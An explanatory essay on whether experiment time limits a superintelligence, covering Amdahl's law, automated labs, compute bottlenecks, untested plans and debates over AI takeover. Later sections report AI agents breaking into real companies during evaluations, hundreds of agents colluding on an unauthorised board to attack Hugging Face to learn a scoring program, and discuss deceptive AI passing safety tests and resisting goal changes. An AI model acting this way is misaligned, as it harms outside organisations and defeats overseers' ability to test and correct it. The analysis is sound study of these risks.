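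*Think Twice* also describes a hypothetical mind running ten million times faster than ours. In about two hours, it would experience as much time as has passed since the founding of Rome. At that speed, a three-year study of mice would feel like 30 million years.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less, because the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose thinking takes a share f of the time a project needs. If thinking becomes s times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

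1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, even instant thought would only double its speed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* and illustrate it with a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, making it only 2.5 times as fast overall.

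Nobody has good figures for f in biology. The formula also assumes that thinking and waiting never overlap. Scientists often think about one experiment while another is running, and in those cases faster thinking saves even less time.

But the formula holds the waiting fixed, and a superintelligence might be able to shorten it. If the waiting takes 1/w as long as before, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f)/w + f/s)

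If half of a project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, thinking 1,000 times faster makes the project only about twice as fast. Also cutting the waiting to a tenth makes it about 20 times as fast, so the dispute is largely about w, the time spent waiting.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Yudkowsky and Soares think w could be large. When old data or a simulation can't replace a test, they suggest several other things a good reasoner could do:

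- find a different test that is about as reliable and takes less time
- run many quick, unreliable tests side by side
- combine several tests into one and do the extra work of untangling the results
- build better equipment, such as a single bacterium that makes every drug on a list, so that the laboratory has one order to fill instead of many
- build something that will work whichever of its ten best guesses is true, and skip the test.

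Combining tests can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time takes about 512 tests on average, but testing mixtures of them takes only ten. Each sample gets a ten-digit binary number from 0 to 1,023, as in the causal experiments on 1,000 variables. The first test mixes a little of every sample whose first digit is 1, the second mixes those whose second digit is 1, and so on. A test is positive only if the contaminated sample has a 1 in that position, so the ten results together give its number.

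Repeatedly halving the samples also takes ten tests, but each has to wait for the result of the one before. In the binary scheme all ten can run at once, so if a test takes a week, the answer arrives after one week instead of ten.

The saving depends on knowing that only one sample is contaminated. If samples 1 and 2 both are, the results point to sample 3, which is clean. Each mixture contains 512 samples, so the test also has to detect contamination diluted 512-fold. A reasoner that knew less about the samples, or had a less sensitive test, would need more tests.

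Running many quick tests side by side has a similar weakness, because it reduces random error but doesn't help when the tests measure the wrong thing. If each test is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 25 tests is right about 98% of the time. But if a drug cures mice and not people, testing it on more mice won't reveal that it fails in people.

The other suggestions have drawbacks too. Building for ten guesses fails if all ten are wrong, and someone would have to do a lot of biological research before the all-purpose bacterium worked.

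Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence that people think harder when tests are expensive. Programmers try things constantly because software is easy to change, while space probe engineers try hard to get everything right before launch. This is true, but those engineers also test a great deal on the ground. In 2018, the James Webb Space Telescope shed screws and washers during a test that simulated launch noise. Careful thought had not prevented the fault, and the test revealed it while engineers could still fix it.

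### The Human Genome Project

Their historical example is the Human Genome Project, which read the sequence of letters in human DNA. They say it finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, and that most of the mapping happened in the project's last two years.

The Human Genome Project began in October 1990 with a target of 2005, and it ended in April 2003 at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The share of the genome covered rose from about 10% to over 90% in roughly fifteen months, but this rapid progress ended in 2000. The project spent much of its last three years filling gaps and correcting errors.

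A fifteen-year project finished in twelve and a half years went only 1.2 times as fast as planned. The later fall in the cost of reading a human genome supports Yudkowsky and Soares better. It fell from about $100 million in 2001 to less than $1,000 two decades later, because people kept inventing better machines and methods.

DNA sequencing was a good candidate for this because it is a chemical measurement and doesn't require waiting for an organism to grow up. Finding out what the genes do has been much slower, because biologists often have to change a gene and watch what happens to the animal.

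### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looks for a position between instant transformation and Kelly's scepticism. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than people. He then asks how much a project gains from more intelligence alone, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. An air force short of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Similarly, he says, an AI scientist could run short of data or have to wait for cells and animals. Chaos, human laws and habits, or the laws of physics could also limit it.

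Amodei guesses that such an AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, or about ten times the normal speed. If biologists now spend half their time waiting, then by Amdahl's law, reaching that speed would require the AI to cut the waiting to about a fifth of what it is now. He expects it to do so over time by inventing better experimental methods and running many projects in parallel.

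He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of them are new tools such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR since the 1980s, he says, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

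Part of the delay in finding a use for CRISPR was a wait for data, because biologists couldn't find the matches that revealed its purpose until they had sequenced enough viruses. People who make several discoveries may have more money and better laboratories as well as more skill. Still, more good researchers would plausibly have found the use for CRISPR sooner.

Amodei doubts that an AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must be done in sequence and each takes a minimum time. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent because thousands of projects running in parallel could each go through several rounds of slow experiments in ten years, whereas one year is too short for many rounds.

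He thinks clinical trials are slow mostly because the drugs barely work. Weak drugs do need larger trials. The number of patients needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so if a weak drug needs 400 patients in each group, a drug with five times the effect needs about 16. A smaller trial is easier to organise, but doctors must still follow each patient for just as long.

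That matters most for ageing. Amodei hopes for a reliable measurement that shows early on whether a treatment is slowing it, but someone would have to check any such measurement against how long people live. In a footnote he allows that scientists might double the human lifespan within the decade and not know it yet. This concedes a good part of Kelly's argument, since proving that the treatment worked would still take years.

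Tao of Mac (2024), a technology blog, says Amodei's optimism may be overzealous, mainly because new technologies bring unforeseen problems. Amodei says the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias have raised a more serious worry, that missing data and social obstacles could hold progress back however intelligent AI becomes.

Other critics think Amodei underestimates intelligence. Human scientists differ enormously in what they achieve, although their brains are about the same size and run on the same 20 watts. These critics see no reason why the benefits of greater intelligence should run out a little above the best scientists. That is a fair point about how well a mind can think, but it doesn't settle how long experiments take.

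### Laboratories that AI systems run

In some laboratories, an AI system now chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the reason for building them: in much of life science, "the bottleneck is iteration". OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology firm Ginkgo Bioworks, aiming to make protein more cheaply in a liquid extracted from cells rather than in living cells.

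R&D World reports that a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab ran 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 1,400 a week. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell 40% below the previous best and that each litre yielded 27% more protein.

According to *Infrastructure First* (2026), a chemist working by hand rarely manages more than about ten reactions a day, or 50 in a working week. GPT-5's project ran about 28 times as many, but that doesn't mean it did 28 times as much science, because mixing ready-made ingredients is much easier than making a new molecule. *Infrastructure First* also cites reports that Adam, a robot scientist from the 2000s, could already start 1,000 experiments in a day. Nobody gave a human team the same robots and the same number of tests, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices.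 The result also covers only one protein, which is easy to measure because it glows. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant.

Some automated laboratories can also shorten the wait between rounds. Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف* describes PoLARIS, an American system that makes tiny light-emitting crystals. It ran one experiment every six minutes for 12 hours, using each result to adjust the recipe for the next. It could do this because the crystals formed quickly, in small droplets, and instruments measured their light automatically. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes another team that tested 30 catalysts side by side in two hours, and gives much of the credit to the human expertise built into the team's system.

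Setting up the equipment also takes time. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a robot can run five to ten times as many experiments as a person, but planning a single experiment for it could take a scientist and an engineer weeks. Al-Ittihad's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يساعد العلماء على التواصل مع الروبوتات* reports that the laboratory has built an AI program that translates a scientist's description into instructions for the robot. This sort of delay comes from people having to explain things to each other, so intelligence can remove almost all of it.

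AI may already be producing hypotheses faster than people can test them. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, an AI system produced 1,933 hypotheses about how yeast uses 16 amino acids. The researchers chose to test only the hypotheses about five of those amino acids, and people still did some of the physical work, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*.

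The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) finds that automated laboratories can run the whole cycle of experiment and analysis within a limited set-up, but are not general scientists that can work unattended. These successes come from work with materials, chemical mixtures and yeast, which respond in minutes or hours, so the results provide little evidence about experiments that take years.

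### When the experiments run on computers

AI research should suit a fast thinker better than biology does, because its experiments run on computers and don't have to wait for anything to grow. But the experiments need time on expensive chips, usually GPUs, and no company has as many as it wants. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes an AI research agent, reports that using eight GPUs instead of one allows about eight times as many experiments and cuts the search from days to hours.

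More computing power helps only if an AI agent uses it well. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent much faster GPUs, and the average score of its research papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers concluded that the agent's weakness was in designing experiments.

*ComputeWise* (2026) measured how much GPU time such agents waste. About 52% went to necessary work and 22% to unnecessary work, and the GPU was idle for the remaining 26%. The typical run took 1.44 times as long as a well-planned schedule, so better planning would save these agents about a third of their time. That is probably an overestimate, because the researchers kept only tasks on which the waste had persisted, and the well-planned schedules used some information the agents lacked.

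A good reasoner could save more time by not running experiments that would fail. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Someone with better judgement could have skipped some of these, but nobody knows how many were foreseeable failures.

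### How far thinking can replace computing power

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well thinking substitutes for computing power in AI research. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is high, a laboratory with plenty of one input can manage with little of the other. When σ is zero, it needs both in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

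The table shows what happens in their model if thinking increases a thousandfold while computing power stays the same, assuming the two inputs start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 330 times |
| 1 | about 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0 | none |

At 0.5, the model gives the same result as Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking. For any value below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more thinking cannot raise. Runaway improvement in AI software would then require each advance to make the next so much easier to find that human researchers could have set off the runaway on their own. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

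One estimate of σ is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used more of it per employee. The size of this shift implies a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking and computing power good substitutes.

But the companies' best models also grew, so a test at nearly full scale needed more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale tests instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would be useless without extra tests.

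The data can't settle which answer is right. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers had no yearly figures for the computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This fixes the number of full-scale tests in advance, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. A later estimate suggests a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of its research and development computing power used for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

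Both estimates also describe what happened when companies hired more people of roughly the same ability. A much better thinker might learn more from small experiments. If a test with a thousandth of the computing power could predict the full-scale result, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat the ratio of test size to full scale as a fixed number in their model, but a superintelligence might well improve it.

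### Whether AI research can keep speeding itself up

AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms make AI systems more capable. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether this loop is strong enough to make progress accelerate even if the companies add no people or chips. In their model it is, if

A × B × C > 1

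where A is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, B is how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable, and C is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. They estimate from past data that A is about 1 and C about 6.5. B must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

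They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points, and the company's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At 15% per point, the engineers would have become more than nine times as productive.

The 9% is probably too high for that period, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Making engineers more productive also raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, since research needs computing power as well. But the gain from each point seems to be growing as the models improve, so the average could understate the current figure. On these numbers, AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but it could start to fairly soon.

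A shortage of computing power for experiments would lower B, because better AI researchers would have to wait longer to test their ideas. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, but AI researchers also need chips to think. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used by AI coding systems grew a hundredfold in six months. Chips that are running an AI researcher can't run its experiments at the same time, so a company has to divide its chips between the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), another economic model of the same loop, acknowledges that it leaves out this limit.

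The gains may also shrink as the easy improvements run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI system that improves algorithms to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. If the system can't find the harder improvements, progress speeds up for a while and then slows again.

In a note published by METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team call their own figures "very loose". They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

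Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration would probably come first in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. Biology would benefit later and more slowly. An AI system that had made itself far more capable in a month would still have to wait three years for a three-year mouse study, unless it could find a faster test that was just as reliable.

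## Acting on plans that cannot be tested first

An untested plan is one whose new steps nobody has tried before the real attempt. People act on such plans when a test would take too long, cost too much or warn an opponent. For example, a planner who can't wait three years for a mouse study may have to act without it. Whether a superintelligence could succeed with an untested plan depends on how often its predictions are right and on what it would lose by testing first.

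### When a test is worth its cost

In decision theory, a test's value of information is how much better a planner can expect to do by choosing after seeing the result instead of before. If no possible result would change the plan, the value is zero. Otherwise, the test is worth running when its value outweighs the time, resources and risk involved.

Suppose a company is secretly developing a product that depends on five new steps, all of which must work at the launch. Its engineers know that each step has an 80% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Testing a step beforehand would let them fix most of its faults and raise its chance to 97%. But each test also carries a 5% risk that a rival hears of it and ruins the launch. With tests, the chance of success is

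(0.97 × 0.95)⁵ ≈ 66%

so testing doubles it.

A better team might reach 97% per step by thinking alone, which gives it an 86% chance of success. Tests would raise each step to 99%, but the risk of a leak is the same, so the chance of success would fall to about 74% and this team should launch without testing.

In general, let p be a step's chance of working without a test, q its chance with one, and c the chance that the test ends the plan. The test is worth running when q(1 − c) is greater than p, or

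c < 1 − p/q

The first team should therefore accept a risk of up to 17.5% per test, and the second team only about 2%. The table gives each team's chance of success if it chooses correctly.

| Risk that a test ends the plan | Team at 80% per step | Team at 97% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86%, with tests | 95%, with tests |
| 5% | 66%, with tests | 86%, without |
| 10% | 51%, with tests | 86%, without |
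| 20% | 33%, without | 86%, without |

A better reasoner has reason to test less, provided that its confidence is justified. A team that believes it is 97% reliable but is really 80% reliable will skip the tests and have a 33% chance of success, when testing would have given it 66%. The opposite mistake does less harm in this example. A team that is 97% reliable but thinks it is 80% reliable will run the tests and have a 74% chance instead of 86%.

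Tests have a downside in this example only because the company has a secret to keep. A planner who can work openly should test everything. Backup methods can also make up for doubt. If each 80% step had an independent backup that was also 80% likely to work, the step would succeed 96% of the time and the whole plan 82% of the time, without any tests. But if both methods rely on the same mistaken assumption, both will fail.

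### Yudkowsky and Sokolsky on takeover without trials

The best-known argument about an untested plan concerns whether a superintelligence could take over the world. Yudkowsky describes one way this might happen in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. The AI uses what people already know to design a technology far beyond ours, gets someone who doesn't understand the purpose to build the first stage, and acts before anyone notices. He calls this a lower bound because a superintelligence might think of something better.

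Yudkowsky's story suggests that the AI would need few trials, if any, though he doesn't say outright that it would need none. He also says that an AI capable of such work would have to generalise far beyond its training, because a million failed practice runs would be impractical.

In *Contra EY*, Nikita Sokolsky treats the missing trials as the weak point. He grants that people sometimes build things very fast. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists had sequenced the virus. But both relied on decades of earlier work. For inventions with less behind them, he counts much longer periods:

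| Invention | Period counted | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | From the Wright brothers' first work to mass production | 27 |
| Submarine | From a working prototype to one that could sink a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | From Einstein's relativity paper to Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | From the first synthetic mRNA to mass production | 36 |

He concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without human labor. Until then it would depend on people for its electricity, its chips and everything else. Even making a pencil takes miners, loggers, railways and ships, and factories can usually make only what people have set them up to make. An AI that wanted to survive would have to replace all this before turning on the people who run it.

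Readers objected that these periods include more than trial and error. One said that submarines developed slowly partly because there was little pressure to improve them, and that some inventions had to wait for better materials. Mass production also comes later than a working device, and an AI might need only a few copies. The same reader argued that an AI starting in 1760 would have needed many experiments, but one starting now could read the results of experiments people have run since.

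The choice of dates also matters. The atomic bomb took 40 years from relativity, but less than seven from the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, which first gave physicists a definite idea of what to build. The figure for aeroplanes is wrong, because factories had built tens of thousands of them by the end of the First World War. On the other hand, the list leaves out every attempted invention that never worked, which makes invention look easier than it is.

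The 30-year estimate is therefore weak, but rejecting it doesn't mean that no trials are needed. The Wright brothers flew gliders for years and tested up to 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built. One of their problems was a figure for air pressure, in use by engineers since the eighteenth century, that was about 50% too high. Others had already measured lower values, so a careful reader could have caught that error. But nobody had published good data on most of the wing shapes.

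In another exchange, one reader argued that no AI could simulate the physical world well enough to skip experiments, because exact calculations are too large. Others replied that it wouldn't have to, because it could choose designs whose behaviour is easy to calculate, leave a margin for error and keep backup plans. If the strength of a part may vary by 5%, for example, the designer can allow for 10%. The sceptics answered that there may be no predictable design for the job, since chemists often can't predict even fairly simple reactions. Being free to choose the design helps the planner, but it helps least when the technology has to be unlike anything people have built.

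Whether an AI has to work in secret may matter more than any of this. One reader agreed that an AI would need a lot of trial and error, but thought it could go much faster than people if they cooperated with it. Sokolsky himself forecasts that the AI will spend decades winning people's trust and running their factories and laboratories, and then kill everyone. An AI in that position wouldn't need to act on an untested plan, because people would have funded its tests. Sokolsky agrees with Yudkowsky that the danger exists but disagrees about how quickly it would come.

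titotal, the physicist who criticised the falling-apple claim, makes a wider case against takeover plans. They require several very difficult steps, against billions of people who control the physical world and would resort to drastic measures. He also expects any AI to have serious faults, because developers remove mainly the faults that affect its usual work. Bobby Fischer believed absurd conspiracy theories, and this did no harm to his chess. An AI's hidden faults would show when it attempted something it had never been built for. It might also act too early, for fear that a rival AI would overtake it, and a failed attempt would make people more watchful.

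One reader replied that companies will deliberately train AI systems in planning, persuasion, computer security and running large organisations, which are much of what a takeover requires. Another pointed out that after each failure somebody will build a more capable system. titotal answers that defences may improve faster than attackers. This is possible, but neither side can measure which will improve faster.

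Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests that researchers make such arguments more definite by choosing one technology, stating exactly how capable the AI is and what equipment it can use, and then estimating how long the technology would take. Much of the disagreement between Sokolsky and his critics comes from leaving the AI's capabilities and equipment vague, so that they are often talking about different AIs.

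### How often complex things work the first time

Engineers and drug companies keep records of how often something new works at the first attempt. The figures are low:

| First attempt | Success |
|---|---|
| New chip ready for production without a redesign (2024 survey) | 14% |
| Soft landing on the Moon by an organisation new to it, 2019 to mid-2025 | 1 of 7 landed upright |
| Drug entering human trials that later won US approval (2011–2020) | 7.9% |

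The chip figure comes from a survey that Siemens and the Wilson Research Group run every two years. It was 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022. Designers simulate a chip extensively before it is made and understand very well how its parts behave. The most common reason for a redesign is a mistake in the logic. A better reasoner could avoid many of these mistakes without new data, and a proof checker could catch some of them. But the fall since 2020 suggests that designers have used better tools to attempt more complicated chips. The rate also reflects companies' willingness to risk a redesign, which costs millions of dollars and takes months but seldom ruins them.

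A failed Moon landing is more final. Four of the seven organisations failed to land safely on their first attempt, and the landers of two more ended up on their side or nose down but still sent back data. The Japanese company ispace lost its first lander in April 2023. As the craft passed over the rim of a crater, its measured height jumped by about 3 km. The software was set to treat such a large jump as a sensor fault, so it ignored the correct reading. It then calculated that the lander was at ground level when it was still about 5 km up, and the lander ran out of fuel and fell. The company had changed the landing site late, and its simulations hadn't properly covered the new terrain. The lander had the data to correct the error, but its designers had been too confident in their expectations.

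Yudkowsky gives an older example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact 11 months later, three days before the craft was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience from earlier probes, but ground tests couldn't reproduce 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

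Careful engineers can do much better than these examples suggest. Nine of the ten landers that NASA sent to Mars between 1976 and 2021 arrived safely, including the first. In 2012 a hovering rocket stage lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface on cables. Engineers couldn't test the whole sequence on Earth because the gravity and air are different, but it worked the first time. The landing is about the best evidence that an untested combination can succeed, although engineers had tested the parachute, radar and other parts separately.

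Drugs are the least encouraging case. Researchers test a drug on cells and animals before it reaches people, so the 7.9% success rate comes after a great deal of feedback. Drugs fail most often in Phase II, when doctors first look closely at whether they treat the disease, and only 29% get past it. Many of the others fail because nobody understood the disease well enough, and more careful reasoning about the same incomplete data might not have helped.

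Early results for drugs discovered with AI fit this explanation. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 such drugs had passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, compared with about half of all drugs. In Phase II, 4 of 10 had passed, which is close to the usual rate. The samples are small, but AI seems so far to have helped more with predicting how a molecule behaves than with predicting what will cure a patient.

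A planner that needs only one success can make several attempts. If a company starts trials of ten drugs, each with an independent 7.9% chance of approval, there is a 56% chance that at least one will be approved, but the company can find out which one only by running the trials.

### AI agents that acted on real systems

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during tests that were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. The cases show what happens when a capable system acts on a false belief about where it is.

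Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from test environments and gained access to the systems of three organisations. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs across the three incidents.

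*Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, from Mexico Business News, reports that all three models involved mistakenly assumed they were still inside a simulation. Any checking they did before they broke in hadn't corrected that assumption. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that each model behaved differently once evidence emerged that the targets were real. So signs that the shared assumption was wrong didn't reliably produce the same correction.

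The assumption was a reasonable starting point. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so a model that knew this figure would have been right to start out almost certain that its target was fictional. It would have needed about 14.5 bits of evidence that the target was real to reach even odds.

But the value of checking depends on both how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. If breaking into a real company is more than 23,500 times as bad as stopping to ask, a model should ask even before it sees anything suspicious. Once it does, the case for asking is much stronger. Here the answer was also easy to get, since the people running the test could have said whether the target was real.

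Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's models, by contrast, exploited a previously unknown flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR thinks their main motive was to find out how the test's scoring program worked. At least one agent understood what was going on and declined to take part; METR quotes it calling another agent's activity malicious.

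The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research working for METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One reader complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms, so the findings may be incomplete.

The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence of whether an AI could succeed with an untested plan, because the agents had days to try things and could tell each other what they had found. An attempt on a computer takes seconds and uses almost no resources, so an AI can get plenty of feedback there. Worryingly, these agents were getting feedback from the real world when their makers believed they couldn't.

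### Whether the makers of AI get a trial run

The people who build a powerful AI also have to act on a plan that they can't fully test. *AGI Ruin* argues that they must get its goals right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky thinks that people could solve the problem in a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts. His argument runs roughly as follows:

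1. Developers can safely experiment only on AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.
2. A much more capable system will have options and ways of thinking that the weaker ones lacked.
3. Some faults will therefore appear for the first time when they are already dangerous.
4. If such a fault kills everyone, nobody is left to learn from it.

His main example of such a fault is an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. In *Irretrievability* he compares testing such an AI to lending someone ten dollars to see whether you can trust them with a billion.

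An AI with good goals will pass a safe test, and so will an AI with bad goals that is waiting for a better opportunity. If both are certain to pass, the likelihood ratio is 1, so passing the test any number of times gives no evidence about which kind of AI it is. Such tests can still catch an AI that is careless or impatient, but developers need a different kind of evidence to catch a patient one. One reader of *Irretrievability* puts much of his remaining hope in methods for examining a model's internals.

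Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, reject the argument in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between an AI too weak to be dangerous and one too strong to stop. They say that AI systems will pass through a middle stage, much like Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. People can find and correct problems at that stage, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They also say that any act of kindness could hide a bad motive. A colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

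In the cookie example, if good behaviour can't distinguish a kind colleague from a patient poisoner, people rely on their prior knowledge that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent AI. Barnett and colleagues think that ordinary training makes bad goals unlikely, while Yudkowsky thinks it makes them very likely. If he is right about deception, passed tests on weaker systems can't show which view is correct.

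Yudkowsky answers that gradual change in the middle stage doesn't guarantee enough time to react. Germany's army entered France in 1940 one battalion at a time, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between one battalion and the next. A reader of the essay said more precisely that people must notice and correct errors faster than the errors grow. Vapour collected slowly in Mars Observer's pipes, but the slow pace didn't help because nobody noticed the vapour.

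He also warns against relying on later corrections. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers could update its software by radio. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, the lander received a battery update that accidentally overwrote the software for pointing its antenna. The engineers never regained contact, so they could not fix the error. An AI that resisted changes to its goals would block corrections on purpose.

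Other critics accept that there will be a critical try but expect people to be well prepared for it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks experiments will teach people a lot about alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. Sam Marks, another researcher, points out that before AI systems are good at deceiving people, they may try to do it and fail. He expects some risk of catastrophe at each new level of capability, and expects work on weaker systems to reduce that risk. If there were ten levels with a 5% risk at each, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be about 60%. Cutting the risk at each level to 1% would raise that chance to about 90%.

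Yudkowsky says that experiments on weaker systems won't teach developers enough. He denies ever saying that such experiments teach nothing, or that developers must work everything out from theory. The disagreement is therefore about how much of what is learned from weak systems applies to strong ones, and several readers complained that the essay does nothing to settle it. Analogies with wars and space probes can show that preparation sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail for AI.

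The Hugging Face attack shows that developers do get some warnings. One of the investigators calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and adds that it might be the last. Warnings are useful only if people have time to act on them, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up events so much that institutions will have no time for slow trial and error.

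### Can an AI need few experiments if its makers need many?

Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence could carry out an unprecedented plan almost without trials, and that people can't be trusted to build a superintelligence without trials. These claims can both be true because they are about different reasoners. In the example of the secret product, both teams face the same launch, but the team at 80% should test first and the team at 97% shouldn't.

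The tasks also differ, because the makers have to predict a mind more capable than their own, while the AI can choose a plan whose results it finds easy to predict, and perhaps wait until it is confident. The makers may not be able to wait if, as Yudkowsky expects, several competitors reach the same capability within about two years of the first developer.

But his evidence for the second claim counts somewhat against the first. Mars Observer failed although NASA understood the physics, and Yudkowsky concludes that doing something new is dangerous in itself. A superintelligence using a new technology would also be doing something new. To exempt it from this danger, he has to assume that people fail mostly because they reason poorly and seldom because they lack the facts they need. That assumption looks largely right for chips and largely wrong for drugs. For Mars Observer, it depends on whether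 anyone could have predicted the leak from what NASA already knew about its valves.

Like its makers, an AI that planned to build an AI more capable than itself would have to be sure that the new AI shared its goals, and it couldn't safely find out by building it first. It might solve this problem by better reasoning, or it might decide to wait.

Having only one attempt doesn't by itself show who will fail. A reader of *Irretrievability* remarked that both sides in a war get only one try, and that Germany's plan in 1940 worked. If an AI and the people opposing it each have one attempt, the outcome depends on which side predicts better and which has the easier task.

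The critics' views also support each other, because an AI that needs many experiments gives people many chances to notice it preparing. With five tests and a 5% risk of discovery at each, there is about a 23% chance that somebody finds out before the AI acts. Closer monitoring would raise that chance and make testing less attractive to the AI. An AI that could succeed without tests would give no such warning.

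Barnett and colleagues object that a theory which makes predictions only about future superintelligences can't be tested. AI companies could test parts of this one by keeping records on successive models. If better reasoners need fewer trials, each new model should need fewer experiments than the last for the same laboratory task, including tasks unlike any in its training. If experience with weak systems doesn't carry over to strong ones, safety methods that developers perfected on one model should often fail on the next if used unchanged.
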